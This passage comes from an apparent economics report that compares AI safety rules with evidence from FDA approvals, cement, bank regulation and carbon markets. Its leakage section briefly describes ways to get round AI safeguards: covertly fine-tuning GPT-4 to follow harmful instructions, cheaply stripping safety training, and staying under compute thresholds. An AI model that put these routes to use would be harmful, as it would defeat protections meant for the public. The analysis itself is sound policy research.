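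The FDA sometimes moves a type of device to a lower regulatory class, and firms find it hard to predict when. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, used these moves to study what happens when approval becomes cheaper. He compared each reclassified device with similar devices that stayed in the same class, before and after the change.

| | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
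| Entry by new firms, from patent records | +164% to +284% | +72% |
| Entry by new firms, from FDA applications | +600% | No applications to count |
| Price of medical procedures that use the device | No clear change | −32% |
| Serious adverse events | No clear change | Large fall |

The 600% increase starts from a very low base. The number of new firms per type of device rose from about one every ten years to about seven. Firms with the least experience of FDA approval responded most. After a move from Class III to Class II, their applications for new devices rose by about 850%, compared with 50% for the most experienced firms.

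Rogers estimates effects on entry and prices, but does not calculate how much of each dollar of approval cost reaches customers. He also had no long series of device prices, so he measured prices indirectly, using what insurers paid for outpatient procedures that use the devices. An AI model matched procedures to devices. When he used matches made by human coders instead, the estimated price fall was only about 13%.

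Prices fell after devices moved from Class II to Class I, even though that change attracted less entry than the move from Class III to Class II. The devices that moved to Class I were more generic, so new sellers had to compete mainly on price. After moves from Class III to Class II, new patents received two to three times as many citations, which suggests that firms were competing with better products. The missing price effect in this group could also be a problem with the data, since Rogers could link only three of its 12 device types to procedures.

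Adverse events may have fallen because injured patients could sue more easily, rather than because approval had made devices more dangerous. When a device left Class II, its maker lost a legal defence based on having met the FDA's requirements. Rogers finds larger safety gains among big companies, which have more to lose in court, and none after a later deregulation, when the defence had already gone. The FDA had also chosen the safer devices in each class to deregulate. His estimates suggest that a move from Class III to Class II improves safety only once a type of device has been on the market for about 30 years. Frontier AI models are far younger than that, so the study is much better evidence for lighter rules on mature products than for light rules on new ones.

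### Old drugs that suddenly needed approval

The FDA's Unapproved Drugs Initiative made approval harder to avoid. Until 1962, a company could sell a drug in the United States after showing only that it was safe. A law that year also required companies to show that their drugs worked, but hundreds of older drugs stayed on sale without meeting this requirement. Under the initiative, which began in 2006, the FDA told the makers of these drugs to apply for approval or stop selling them.

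*Study Finds FDA Action on Unapproved Drugs Led to Higher Prices* (Mezher, 2017) describes a study of 34 drug classes affected by the FDA's initiative on unapproved drugs. Researchers compared the two years before the FDA acted, or a company volunteered for approval, with the two years after. In the 26 classes with price data, the lowest average wholesale price rose by a median of 37%. For ten products that won approval, the median increase was 122%. The share of classes with shortages rose from half to almost three-quarters, and the median length of a shortage rose from 31 days to 217.

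Five years after approval, the median number of manufacturers of eight drugs had fallen from 5.5 to 3.0, according to Craven (2021) in *Drug labeling authority, UDI program reviewed by Harvard-based researchers*. Five of the drugs rose in price, by a median of 157%.

These price increases are too large to attribute to the cost of an application. The FDA ordered unapproved rivals off the market, and the first company to win approval was often the only seller for a period. The median period across 21 approved drugs was 3.42 years. The best-known case is colchicine, a gout treatment. Thirty pills had cost less than $1, but the retail price rose to almost $200 after one manufacturer won exclusive rights, according to *Addressing the challenge of high-priced prescription drugs*. The studies therefore measure the combined effect of approval costs, forced exit and temporary monopoly. They also compare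 prices before and after without a control group, so the measured increases could include some that would have happened anyway.

The government ended the initiative in late 2020. The official reasons were higher prices, shortages and monopolies on old drugs, according to *FDA ends Unapproved Drugs Initiative* in Becker's Hospital Review. The government revived the initiative in May 2021, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

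Regulators can also push firms out with recurring fees. Under a 2012 law, makers of generic drugs paid the FDA an annual fee for each facility, starting when they filed an application, so a new firm could owe fees before it had sold anything. *Economic Impacts of the Generic Drug User Fee Act Fee Structure* notes that these fees, unlike the FDA's earlier fees for other drugs, had no exemption for small businesses or first-time applicants. A company with three products had to recover a facility fee from far fewer sales than a company with three hundred. Since Congress changed the rule in 2017, a facility owes the annual fee only after the FDA approves a generic drug application that names it.

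Berndt, Conti and Murphy (2018), in *The Generic Drug User Fee Amendments*, found that the number of facilities making generic drugs or their ingredients fell by 10% to 11% between 2013 and 2017. The decline is consistent with fees driving some plants out, but manufacturing also moved abroad in those years. The figures are a simple count with no comparison group, so they don't show how many plants would have closed without the fees.

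### What buyers learn from an approval

Economists have argued since the 1970s about whether approval rules reduce entry. Sam Peltzman, who studied the 1962 drug law, is usually cited for the view that strict review raises the cost of entry and discourages innovation. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues replied in 2010 that review can encourage entry by increasing demand, because buyers trust approved products more. Rogers presents his own study as evidence on this dispute.

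A law can reduce the number of new drugs by keeping useless ones off the market, which benefits patients, or by discouraging companies from developing good ones, which harms them. The number of new drugs alone therefore can't show whether the law helped patients.

Carpenter's argument implies that approval raises both V and F in the entry condition. Suppose the $5 million approval process gives customers information that makes each unit worth 62 cents more to them. A fourth firm would then earn just over $17 million before its one-off costs, which is enough for it to enter. The price would be $9.12 instead of $9.00, and customers would be 50 cents a unit better off. If the information were worth only 30 cents a unit, the fourth firm would stay out.

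Whether approval is worth its cost therefore depends partly on how much the tests reveal. Under the Unapproved Drugs Initiative, they revealed little. New clinical trials supported approval in only two of the 19 classes with an approved drug. The rest relied on reviews of existing literature, tests of equivalence to another product, or both. The case for testing is stronger for new heart stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open. According to a study described by LSE, stricter trials create value by reducing uncertainty about a stent's quality, but buyers then get fewer products and get them later.

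An AI safety test is most likely to raise demand enough to cover its cost when it measures qualities that customers care about, such as how often a model makes errors or leaks private data. A business might pay more for a model that had passed such a test, and little-known developers would gain most, because customers have less reason to trust them already. A test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon mainly protects people who are not the developer's customers, so it is less likely to cover its cost this way, though it may still be well worth requiring.

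### Cement after the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments

The closest study of a rule that raised entry costs is of the American cement industry. Cement is expensive to transport, so plants compete in regional markets, and the median market has four firms. In 1990, Congress amended the Clean Air Act and required every new cement plant to go through rigorous environmental certification. Industry sources put the extra cost at $5 million to $10 million per plant. Existing plants needed operating permits at a similar cost. The cost of making cement hardly changed, because final emission standards for the newly regulated pollutants did not arrive for another 12 years.

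In *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, Ryan (2012) estimated how this affected competition. In his model, firms in a regional market repeatedly choose how much to produce, whether to change their capacity, and whether to leave. Firms outside the market learn what a new plant would cost them and build one if they expect to earn more than that. All firms consider what their rivals are likely to do in future. Economists call such a model dynamic, whereas a static analysis holds the set of firms fixed.

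Nobody outside the companies can observe the full cost of entry, so Ryan inferred it. He first used data from 1980 to 1999 to describe how firms behaved in different situations, such as how often they entered a market with a given amount of existing capacity. He then searched for the costs that would make this behaviour profitable. If firms rarely enter a market that looks lucrative, for example, entry must be expensive. His data contain 15 entries before 1990 and four after. He estimates that the average cost of entry rose by 22%, from about $183 million to $223 million.

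Finally, he simulated the same market with the old and the new entry costs. One version started with two established firms, as a mature market would, and the other started with none. Each simulation ran for 200 periods.

| Effect of the higher entry cost | Mature market | New market |
|---|---|---|
| Periods with four active firms | From 132 to 78 | From 136 to 84 |
| Average price per ton | +$1.44 | +$1.47 |
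| Consumers' surplus | −2.8% | −3.4% |
| Producers' profit | +4.2% | −25% |
| Total surplus per market | −$30 million | −$120 million |

In the mature market, the established firms gain because fewer rivals enter. The largest firm's profit rises by $33 million, far more than it would have paid for its operating permit. A static analysis would count only the cost of the permit, so it would show a loss for that firm instead of a gain. It would also omit the loss to consumers from prices rising by about 2%.

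Producers in the new market do not gain, because they all pay the higher entry cost. Firms also accept higher costs to get in when they expect few rivals later, and this uses up the extra profit. An entry cost protects firms that were in the market before it applied.

Ryan multiplied the losses by the country's 27 regional markets, for a total of $810 million to $3.2 billion. The lower figure is much more realistic. The upper one assumes that the whole industry starts again from nothing, and Ryan gives it little weight. Neither figure includes the benefits of cleaner air, so neither shows that the amendments were a mistake. The estimates are also imprecise. The $810 million has a standard error of $486 million, and the gain to producers in the mature market is less than twice its standard error.

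Ryan estimated that entry costs rose by $40 million, while industry sources expected certification to cost $5 million to $10 million. Delays and uncertainty about later emission standards could explain some of the gap. The model infers entry costs from how rarely firms entered after 1990, so anything else that discouraged new plants in those years could also have raised the estimate. The price increase is a simulation result, not an observed pass-through rate.

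### Whether AI safety rules protect the leading developers

Critics accuse the leading AI developers of supporting safety rules because the rules burden their rivals. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that big American developers are warning about risk just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial advantage. The accusation combines four claims: that the rules burden smaller rivals more, that they keep some rivals out of the market, that the leaders gain more from this than the rules cost them, and that the leaders support the rules for this reason.

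The evidence supports the claim about smaller rivals where no threshold exempts them from the requirements. The Future Society's estimates imply a heavier burden on developers of smaller models, and Rogers's results show that inexperienced firms benefit most when approval becomes easier. But the $500 million revenue threshold in the American state laws exempts almost all start-ups from the heavier duties.

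A requirement that applies only above $500 million in revenue may still deter a start-up that hopes to grow, but much less than a cost it has to pay before its first sale. Suppose the start-up has a one in ten chance of ever reaching that revenue. If meeting the requirement costs $10 million, it reduces the start-up's expected profit by $1 million, or less after discounting for the wait, whereas a $10 million approval process before release would reduce it by the full $10 million.

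There is little evidence that current rules keep any firm out. The Future Society's estimate of compliance costs is small even compared with the cost of a single training run, whereas the large effects Ryan found in cement came from a 22% increase in the cost of entry. But the certification that industry sources described would have added only 3% to 5% to the cost of a cement plant, so official and industry estimates may leave out much of what deters a new firm.

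The number of frontier developers in the OECD's count has grown, so entry was possible, but most of that growth came before the laws took effect and is weak evidence of how they affect entry.

A stricter law could have a much larger effect. If approving a frontier model cost $75 million, the average for a Class III device, that would be less than 4% of the roughly €2 billion that The Future Society counts as investment in the largest models, but 75% of a $100 million training run by a firm that already had access to chips. The wait could matter even more, since only about three months separate the best open-weight model from the best closed ones. If a new developer had to wait ten months for approval, the average for a Class II device, while its rivals' approved models kept improving, its model could be out of date before the first sale.

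Established firms can gain from a rule that raises costs, as they did in the cement industry. A cement company that keeps its old plant avoids the certification required of a new one, but a leading AI developer has to pay to test and document every new model, just as entrants do. The developer still has an advantage over entrants because its compliance staff are experienced and it can spread their salaries over more sales. No study has estimated the size of that advantage for AI, so we don't know whether it is worth more than the rules cost.

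The current laws also do little to protect American developers from Chinese open-weight models, because American companies can host those models and the state laws don't require them to monitor how the models are used. A ban on hosting them would protect American developers far more than any reporting duty would, so the accusation deserves more weight when a developer supports that kind of rule.

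The claim about motives has the least support. Not all incumbents favour safety rules. OpenAI and Meta, for example, opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Industry also heavily influenced the negotiations in which New York's legislature dropped its audit requirement, although a large developer can bear the fixed cost of an annual audit more easily than a smaller one can.

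A developer may support a rule because it believes the risk is serious. It may already do what the rule requires and want its rivals to bear the same cost, which would help it even if no firm left the market. Or it may want to keep new firms out. Its position on exemptions is better evidence of its motive than its general support, because a developer that wanted to keep out start-ups would have a reason to oppose the $500 million threshold, while one mainly worried about the most capable models could accept it.

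## Bank rules, size thresholds and unregulated lenders

California's $500 million threshold exempts small developers from the heavier duties, but customers can then switch to them from the larger firms the rule covers. Banking is a useful comparison because regulated banks compete with other lenders that offer similar loans under lighter rules. Bank rules also have a similar aim to AI safety requirements, since they make banks protect against rare, large losses that could otherwise fall on depositors, other banks and taxpayers.

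Banks have passed much of the cost of regulation on to customers, especially those who could not easily leave, and some lending has moved to firms outside the rules. AI developers and their customers have similar incentives to move, but there is little sign so far that safety rules have caused them to.

### Capital requirements and loan rates

A capital requirement makes a bank fund a minimum share of its assets, weighted by risk, with its owners' money instead of deposits or other debt. If borrowers default, the owners' money absorbs the losses first.

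Owners usually expect a higher return than depositors do, so the capital requirement makes each new loan more expensive to fund. It is therefore a marginal cost, like the cost of running a monitoring model on every answer. The cost may be small, because a bank with more capital is safer and its owners may accept a lower return. Economists disagree about how much lower, which partly explains why their estimates of the cost vary so widely. In earlier work, one extra percentage point of required capital raises loan rates by an estimated 2 to 20 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

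Glancy and Kurtzman (2018), in *How do Capital Requirements Affect Loan Rates*, studied a change that American regulators proposed in 2012. From January 2015, banks would need $12 of capital instead of $8 for every $100 they lent to certain risky construction projects. The rule also covered loans made before that date, so a loan due in 2017 would need the extra capital for part of its life, while one due in 2014 would not. By comparing loans that differed in this way, they estimated that the rule raised interest rates by 38 basis points, or 9.5 for each extra percentage point of capital. On a $1 million loan, that is $3,800 a year. Almost all of the increase came from banks with little capital to spare, and they found no such increase for types of property loan that the rule didn't cover.

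The owners' share depends on how much more capital costs than debt, which the study did not measure. If the difference is 9.5 percentage points, replacing $4 of debt with capital for every $100 lent costs the bank 38 cents a year, and borrowers paid all of it. If the difference is 15 points, the cost is 60 cents and borrowers paid 63% of it.

British estimates are similar. *Revisiting the economic cost of bank capital* (D'Amario, de-Ramon and Francis, 2026) uses data from 1991 to 2024 and finds that an extra percentage point of capital adds about 7 to 10 basis points to the interest margin on corporate loans, but has no statistically significant long-run effect on mortgages. Corporate loans tend to be riskier and shorter-term, so a bank that needs to use less capital adjusts them first. The British study relies on how capital and loan margins moved together over three decades, which is weaker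 evidence of cause than Glancy and Kurtzman's comparison of individual loans.

### Taxes on banks

Hungary introduced a tax on bank assets in 2010, at 0.53% for large banks and 0.15% for small ones. In *Incidence of Bank Levy and Bank Market Power*, Capelle-Blancard and Havrylchyk (2013) compared the two groups before and after the tax. Relative to small banks, large banks raised rates on existing mortgages by 108 basis points for forint loans and 57 for foreign-currency loans. Capelle-Blancard and Havrylchyk found no increase for new borrowers or for small business loans.

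Existing mortgage holders had little choice, because their banks could change the interest rate unilaterally and charged high fees for early repayment. New borrowers could compare offers. A business that has built its software around one AI model is somewhere between the two, since switching models is costly but possible.

The Hungarian estimates are imprecise. Large banks' overall margins rose by 0.84 percentage points a year relative to small banks', more than twice the 0.38-point difference in tax rates. When the comparison included cooperative banks, the increase was only about 0.24 points. The estimate for small business loans in forints is too uncertain to rule out an increase of half a percentage point.

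The government also initially based the tax on each bank's 2009 assets, so a new loan did not increase the bill. That would make the tax a fixed cost, which could by itself explain why rates on new loans did not rise. Capelle-Blancard and Havrylchyk think banks soon expected the government to update the base, which would make new loans add to later bills.

In 2018 Spain moved an existing mortgage tax from borrowers to banks without changing the tax rate. This provides an unusual test of Jenkin's principle that how the burden of a tax is shared does not depend on who must pay it. If the principle held exactly, mortgage rates would have risen by enough to offset the whole change. Jiménez Zambrano, Martínez-Miera and Peydró (2024), in *Who Truly Bears (Bank) Taxes*, compared areas that had the tax with areas that were exempt or had different tax rates. They found that banks passed most, but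 not all, of the tax on to borrowers.

Households differed widely from the average. In the published version, Jiménez and colleagues report that banks passed on the whole tax to low-income households and none of it to high-income ones. They suggest that borrowers did not take full account of the tax when they had to pay it themselves, and that richer households could bargain harder. So the choice of who pays can matter when customers overlook a charge and the seller negotiates with each of them. Large businesses that negotiate their own AI contracts may similarly avoid a cost that smaller customers pay.

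### The cap on debit-card fees

When an American shopper pays by debit card, the shop pays a fee to the shopper's bank. The Durbin Amendment, part of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, led the Federal Reserve to cap this fee for banks with more than $10 billion in assets. In October 2011, these banks' fee on an average $38 purchase fell from 43 cents to 24 cents. Smaller banks could still collect 43 cents. The amendment's supporters expected shops to pass their savings on to customers.

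In *Price Regulation in Two-Sided Markets*, Mukharlyamov and Sarin (2019) compared banks above and below the threshold and estimated that the large banks lost $5.5 billion a year. Those banks recovered 42% of the loss by charging for accounts. The share of basic checking accounts that were free to everyone fell from 61% to 28%, and the average monthly fee rose from $3.07 to $5.92. Customers with low balances paid most of the increase, because a large enough balance exempted an account from the fee.

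To see what shops did with their savings, Mukharlyamov and Sarin used daily prices from petrol stations in the ten most populous states. Stations saved most where many customers held debit cards from large banks. Prices fell only where the savings were large, and overall the stations passed on at most 28%. Applying that figure to all shops gives these annual totals:

| Source of gain or loss ($ billion a year) | Banks | Shops | Consumers |
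|---|---|---|---|
| Card fees | −5.5 | +5.5 | – |
| Account fees | +2.3 | – | −2.3 |
| Retail prices | – | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Total | −3.2 | +4.0 | −0.8 |

The 28% is an upper limit, so consumers may have lost more than $0.8 billion. If shops kept all their savings, consumers would have lost $2.3 billion. But petrol stations account for only about 15% of the savings, and other shops may have behaved differently.

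Other studies disagree about both figures. *Competition and complementarities in retail banking* (Kay, Manuszak and Vojtech, 2018) found that banks recovered more than 90% of their lost income through account fees. Mukharlyamov and Sarin think this estimate is too high because deposits at large banks were growing at the time, which would have increased fee income anyway.

The Progressive Policy Institute's *The Unanticipated Costs and Consequences of Federal Reserve Regulation of Debit* (2025) cites a survey taken a year after the cap, in which 1.2% of merchants had passed on any savings, 21.6% had raised prices and 77.2% had changed nothing. The survey doesn't show what merchants would have charged without the cap. The Merchants Payments Coalition's *MPC Hill Blast*, by contrast, quotes a Harvard working paper finding that small restaurants pass on card fees roughly one for one. The coalition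 campaigns for lower fees, so it has a reason to select that result, but small restaurants may well differ from petrol stations.

Shops may also have saved less than they expected. In the published version of their study, Mukharlyamov and Sarin (2025) conclude that customers' faster switch to credit cards, which have higher fees, probably reduced the savings and may have eliminated them. NBER's *Who Ultimately Pays Credit Card Interchange Fees* (2026) describes newer research estimating that people with debit cards from large banks lost about $9.6 billion in rewards and free accounts, while credit-card users gained through lower retail prices. However, the research assumes that merchants pass card fees on when it calculates who pays them, so it cannot show how much merchants actually passed on.

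The banks could recover their losses elsewhere because an account bundles several services. Once each account earned less from card purchases, banks had less reason to attract customers with free accounts. Similarly, if a rule made each subscriber less profitable, an AI developer that runs a free plan to win future subscribers might make that plan less generous.

### Staying below a size threshold

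The $10 billion threshold gave banks just below it a reason not to grow. Suppose such a bank's customers make 100 million debit-card purchases a year. If the bank crossed the threshold, it would lose 19 cents on each purchase, or $19 million a year. If it earns a profit of 1% on its assets, it would have to add another $1.9 billion in assets to make up the loss. When firms cluster just below a threshold, economists call it bunching.

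A bank has less reason to stay small if it can recover the lost income. At a 42% recovery rate, the bank in the example would need only $1.1 billion of extra assets, and at 90%, $190 million. These figures are too low, because raising account fees would drive away some customers, and the bank would lose its profit on them.

Kay and colleagues found that banks did not strategically avoid the $10 billion threshold. But few banks are near it, which makes avoidance hard to detect. In Mukharlyamov and Sarin's sample of 451 bank holding companies, only 46 were above the threshold.

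Other evidence suggests that Dodd-Frank's thresholds did affect some banks. The act added duties at $10 billion and again at $50 billion. In *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, Alvero, Ando and Xiao inferred the cost of these duties from distortions in the number of banks just below each threshold. If a bank gives up profitable growth to avoid a rule, that is evidence of what it expects the rule to cost. They concluded that the costs were substantial, but significantly lower than the banks reported.

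Fixed compliance costs burden small banks more than large ones, as they do small AI developers. Exempting banks below a size threshold spares them these costs, but a higher threshold leaves more lending uncovered.

### Lending outside the banks

Lenders that take no deposits, often called shadow banks, escape most bank capital rules. Their share of new American home mortgages nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. The best-known study of their growth is *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (2018), by Greg Buchak, Gregor Matvos, Tomasz Piskorski and Amit Seru. It examined four increases in the regulatory burden on banks, including higher capital requirements. Banks lent less in the areas where these increases affected them most, and shadow banks filled part of the gap. In the economists' model, regulation accounts for about 60% of shadow banks' growth and better technology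 for about 30%.

Shadow banks can replace banks only for some kinds of loan. They have no deposits to fund a 30-year mortgage, so they mostly make loans they can quickly sell to investors. In a later paper, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues accounted for this limit and for banks' own ability to sell loans instead of keeping them. They found that changes in the market where lenders sell their loans, such as large purchases by the central bank, affect lending much more than changes in capital requirements do. A bank short of capital can still make a mortgage and sell it, or a shadow bank can make the loan instead.

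Seru (2019) argued in a lecture that regulators need to analyse a policy's effects on banks and shadow banks together. A regulator that looked only at banks might see them make fewer risky mortgages and conclude that the policy had worked, even if shadow banks were making the same mortgages.

Competitors that are exempt from a tax also limit how much of its cost other firms can pass on to customers. In *Bank Tax and Deposit Competition*, Galluzzi, Liu and Pan studied American state taxes on banks. Banks passed the taxes on by paying depositors less interest, especially where they had few competitors. Higher taxes also discouraged new banks from entering. Institutions in the same state that did not owe the tax did not lower their rates, so depositors could avoid the cost by moving to them.

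Activity can also move within a single firm, under the same regulator. After Spain shifted its mortgage tax, the most affected banks made more consumer loans, which the tax did not cover. These loans were much riskier than mortgages, and more of them later defaulted.

Companies can now borrow from private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to businesses. Regulation may have helped these funds grow, but so may faster decisions and investors' search for higher returns. Moving a loan to a fund does not always make it riskier. Suppose a bank would have lent a company $100, including $8 of its owners' money. Instead, it lends $50 to a fund, which adds $50 from its investors and lends the company the full $100. The fund's investors absorb the first $50 of losses, so the bank may be safer even though the loan has partly left the regulated system. If the fund instead borrowed $95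 and its investors put in only $5, its lenders would have less protection than the original bank's depositors.

### The edges of an AI safety rule

Economists use the term "leakage" for the movement of activity to firms or places that a rule doesn't cover. Leakage can cross borders, as when foreign banks replace domestic ones, but it can also happen within a country, as the mortgage evidence shows. Activity can move outside AI safety rules in at least four ways.

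A developer could stay just below a threshold by limiting a model's computation or its own revenue. Holding down revenue makes little sense for a fast-growing company. Suppose crossing $500 million triggers $5 million in annual costs and the developer earns 20 cents on each extra dollar of revenue. It would need another $25 million in revenue to cover those costs, which would take less than a month if its revenue doubles every year. Splitting up the company wouldn't avoid California's revenue threshold, because the law counts affiliates' revenue.

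The computation threshold is easier to stay under. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites an analysis of ways to improve a model after its main training. Most of them raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training computation. A developer could therefore train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and add 1% for fine-tuning, for a total of about 9.1 × 10²⁵. The model would still be below the American threshold of 10²⁶, but on some tasks it might perform like one trained with 4.5 × 10²⁶. The gains vary by task, so a developer could not rely on this method to match a larger model at everything. The method gives developers an incentive to stay below the threshold, but this doesn't show that any developer has done so because of a safety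 law.

Customers could also move to open-weight models run by companies that have no duty to monitor them. Much usage already falls outside the rules, but there is no evidence that the rules caused it. Open-weight models' share of OpenRouter usage rose and fell sharply during 2025, before California's law took effect, and their low prices would attract customers anyway. Better evidence would be a shift to these companies just after a rule made regulated models more expensive or restrictive, especially among customers whose requests the new safeguards blocked.

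A developer could avoid many duties by keeping its most capable model for internal use, since those duties begin only when it releases a model. It could still use the model to write software or do research, but it would give up the revenue from selling access. The incentive to do this is strongest when the model is worth more to the developer's own research than to customers. California closes part of this gap by requiring large developers to report on the risks of internal use. Developers also use models internally for ordinary reasons, such as testing before release, so internal use alone is not evidence that they are avoiding a rule.

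Finally, another company could modify a model after its developer has complied. Williams and colleagues report that researchers have cheaply removed models' safety training while keeping most of their capabilities. In one experiment, researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's service so that it would act on harmful instructions. In another, fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safeguards, so a company may undo a safety measure without meaning to.

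Modification is common. Williams and colleagues note that the Hugging Face platform reportedly hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. The number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which permits modification, rose from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023. Most of them presumably wanted a model that suited their work, and the EU's duties on general-purpose models can't have caused the growth because they began later. Verified cases of modifications causing real harm are scarce, though such harm is hard to trace. The evidence shows that companies can undo safeguards, but not that safety rules have made them do so more often.

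### Weaker substitutes and equally dangerous ones

A dollar borrowed from a shadow bank buys as much as one from a bank, so borrowers care mainly about the interest rate and the terms. AI models differ more, so a customer who switches to avoid a safeguard may get worse answers. That limits how many will switch, so the mortgage figures are a poor guide to how much AI activity would move.

The source of the danger also differs between banking and AI. Bank rules exist partly because banks fund long loans with deposits that customers can withdraw at any time. Much of that danger disappears when a loan moves to a fund whose investors have agreed to leave their money in for years. But an AI model that can help someone attack a power grid is just as useful to the attacker no matter who runs it.

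A developer's lost revenue is therefore a poor measure of whether a safety rule is working. Suppose a developer has a million customers who each pay the same amount, and 100 of them want to use the model for serious harm. Without safeguards, all 100 would succeed. A rule requires the developer to add a filter that stops 95% of those who try. The table compares the results with no unfiltered model available, with an equally capable one at the same price, and with a cheap one on which only a tenth of such attempts succeed. In the last two cases, 80 of the 100 switch to the unfiltered model. The cheap model also attracts 100,000 ordinary customers.

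| Unfiltered alternative | Developer's lost revenue | People who succeed in causing harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5 |
| Equally capable, same price | 0.008% | 81 |
| Much weaker, but cheap | 10% | 9 |

The developer loses almost no revenue when the alternative is equally capable, because few of its customers have a reason to leave. But those who leave are the ones the rule was meant to stop, so it prevents only 19 harmful acts instead of 95. When the alternative is weaker, the developer loses a tenth of its revenue, but the rule still prevents 91 harmful acts.

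Accidents are different because they can happen to customers who mean no harm. If a rule makes a model less likely to delete a company's files by mistake, the protection is lost roughly in proportion to the number of customers who switch to less reliable models. The developer's lost sales are then a better guide to how much of the rule's safety benefit has been lost.

Open-weight models may gain dangerous abilities about three months after closed ones, in line with the gap on general benchmarks. A filter on closed models alone would then delay some misuse by about three months instead of preventing it. The delay could still be worthwhile if, for example, software companies used it to fix the vulnerabilities that new models can find.

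## Whether AI development would move abroad

Developers can also avoid a safety rule by moving work to another country, and critics often warn that strict rules will drive AI development abroad. This warning can refer to four different outcomes. A developer may move its headquarters or staff, build its data centres elsewhere, withhold a product from one market, or stay where it is and lose sales to foreign rivals.

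The laws now in force give developers little reason to move staff or data centres, because the duties cost little to meet and developers would escape few of them by moving. Companies have delayed AI products in Europe, but mostly because of privacy and competition law. Foreign rivals could gain sales if a rule raised costs for only some sellers, and a country could lose its technical lead during a long enforced pause in training.

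### When a move pays

A developer gains from moving only if the cost it avoids is greater than the cost of the move plus any profit it loses through reduced access to a market:

A > M + L

When a company loses sales to a foreign rival, its customers make the decision, so the same comparison applies to them.

| What moves | Cost avoided (A) | Cost of moving (M) | Lost access (L) |
|---|---|---|---|
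| Headquarters or staff | Duties that depend on where the developer works | Relocation, resignations, interrupted research | None, unless the old home market restricts its sales |
| Data centres | Duties that depend on where the chips are | New sites, power supply and permits | Usually none |
| A product, withheld or delayed | Duties on selling it in that market | Very little | Profit from that market |
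| Customers, to a foreign rival | Higher prices or unwanted safeguards | Rewriting and retesting software | Any loss of quality or support |

Suppose moving abroad would cost a developer $500,000 for each of 1,000 researchers and delay a model worth $100 million a week by 13 weeks. The move would cost $1.8 billion in total. At $1.5 million a quarter, the figure used earlier for Anthropic, paperwork and evaluations would take 300 years to cost as much.

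A rule that held back every model built in the country for six months could justify moving abroad much sooner. The wait would cost the developer $2.6 billion in lost sales if its next model still arrived on its original date. If all its later models were also six months late and no rival took its customers, the wait would cost only about $200 million in interest, and the developer would do better to stay.

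### Pollution rules and imports

Economists have studied these decisions longest in manufacturing, where strict pollution rules might send production to countries with laxer ones. Many early studies compared industries at a single point in time and found no such effect. Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, explain why those comparisons could mislead. Mexico, for example, had an advantage in labour-intensive goods, which tend to be clean to make, so the United States imported many goods from Mexico that American producers could make with low pollution costs. Also, if the dirtiest factories in a sector close, the sector's average pollution cost falls, so it appears to be lightly regulated just as its imports rise.

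Levinson and Taylor studied US trade with Canada and Mexico in about 130 manufacturing sectors from 1977 to 1986. Net imports rose most in the sectors whose pollution control costs rose most. In their preferred estimates, a 1% increase in those costs raised net imports by 0.4% from Mexico and 0.6% from Canada. For the average sector, the extra imports equalled about 10% of the growth in trade with the two countries.

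Those estimates use only the changes in cost predicted by conditions in a sector's home states, such as local incomes and pollution from other industries. These predictors fail a standard validity test, so the exact sizes of the estimates are doubtful. A simpler analysis without the predictors also shows an effect, though a smaller one.

*Pollution Havens* (2022) lists four American studies, including this one, and all four find that stricter environmental policy raises net imports. None of them measures how much production increased abroad. Net imports may have risen because American firms moved their factories or because foreign firms took their customers.

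Heavily regulated industries may also be the hardest to move. Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2005), in *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, found that the industries with the largest pollution control costs were the least mobile. For most industries, these costs were small and unrelated to trade, but they clearly affected imports from developing countries and trade in polluting industries that could move easily.

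In Levinson and Taylor's data, pollution costs in the average sector rose by 0.64% of value added, which is revenue minus the cost of bought-in materials. In the earlier illustration, paperwork and evaluations cost Anthropic 0.01% of its revenue, and monitoring cost 2%. Value added and revenue are different measures, but the comparison suggests that reporting duties cost too little to visibly affect trade in AI services, while compulsory monitoring might.

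### Leakage from carbon markets

Economists measure carbon leakage as the rise in emissions elsewhere for each tonne that a policy prevents at home. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed simulations and studies of what happened after carbon markets opened. The observed results differ a good deal from the simulated ones.

| What researchers examined | Kind of evidence | Result |
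|---|---|---|
| Total leakage | Simulated, 25 studies | 27% on average, ranging from −8% to 90% |
| International trade in goods | Observed, 3 studies | No significant effect |
| Emissions moved between sites of one company | Observed, 4 studies | No significant effect |
| Coal power in American states next to a carbon market | Observed | Small increase |
| Investment outside the carbon market | Observed, 4 studies | Clear increase |

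Multinational companies should find it easiest to shift production, since they already have sites in several countries. In *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2022) examined 1,122 multinationals, including 261 covered by the EU's carbon market. They found no sign that the companies had moved emissions out of Europe, and they suggest that modest differences in carbon prices do not cause such moves.

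Free permits probably helped keep these companies in Europe. In 2024 they still covered nearly half of the emissions from power plants and factories in the scheme, according to the European Commission. Studies of what companies did therefore provide little evidence about what would happen if companies had to pay for every permit. A charge on the carbon in imports began to replace the free permits in 2026.

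New investment seems to respond to carbon pricing more than existing factories do. D'Arcangelo and Galeotti (2025), in *Environmental policy and investment location*, found that firms with higher emissions were more likely to invest outside the EU's carbon market. Chen and colleagues cite work on French and German firms that found a stronger effect in industries that need less capital or can move easily. They also report that China's regional pilot carbon markets pushed investment into other regions and countries, even though their price averaged only $5 a tonne.

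The findings on new investment are more relevant to AI than those on existing factories, because developers keep adding data centres. A rule that raised costs only at sites in one country might not cause developers to move chips already installed there, but it could still influence where they put the next data centre.

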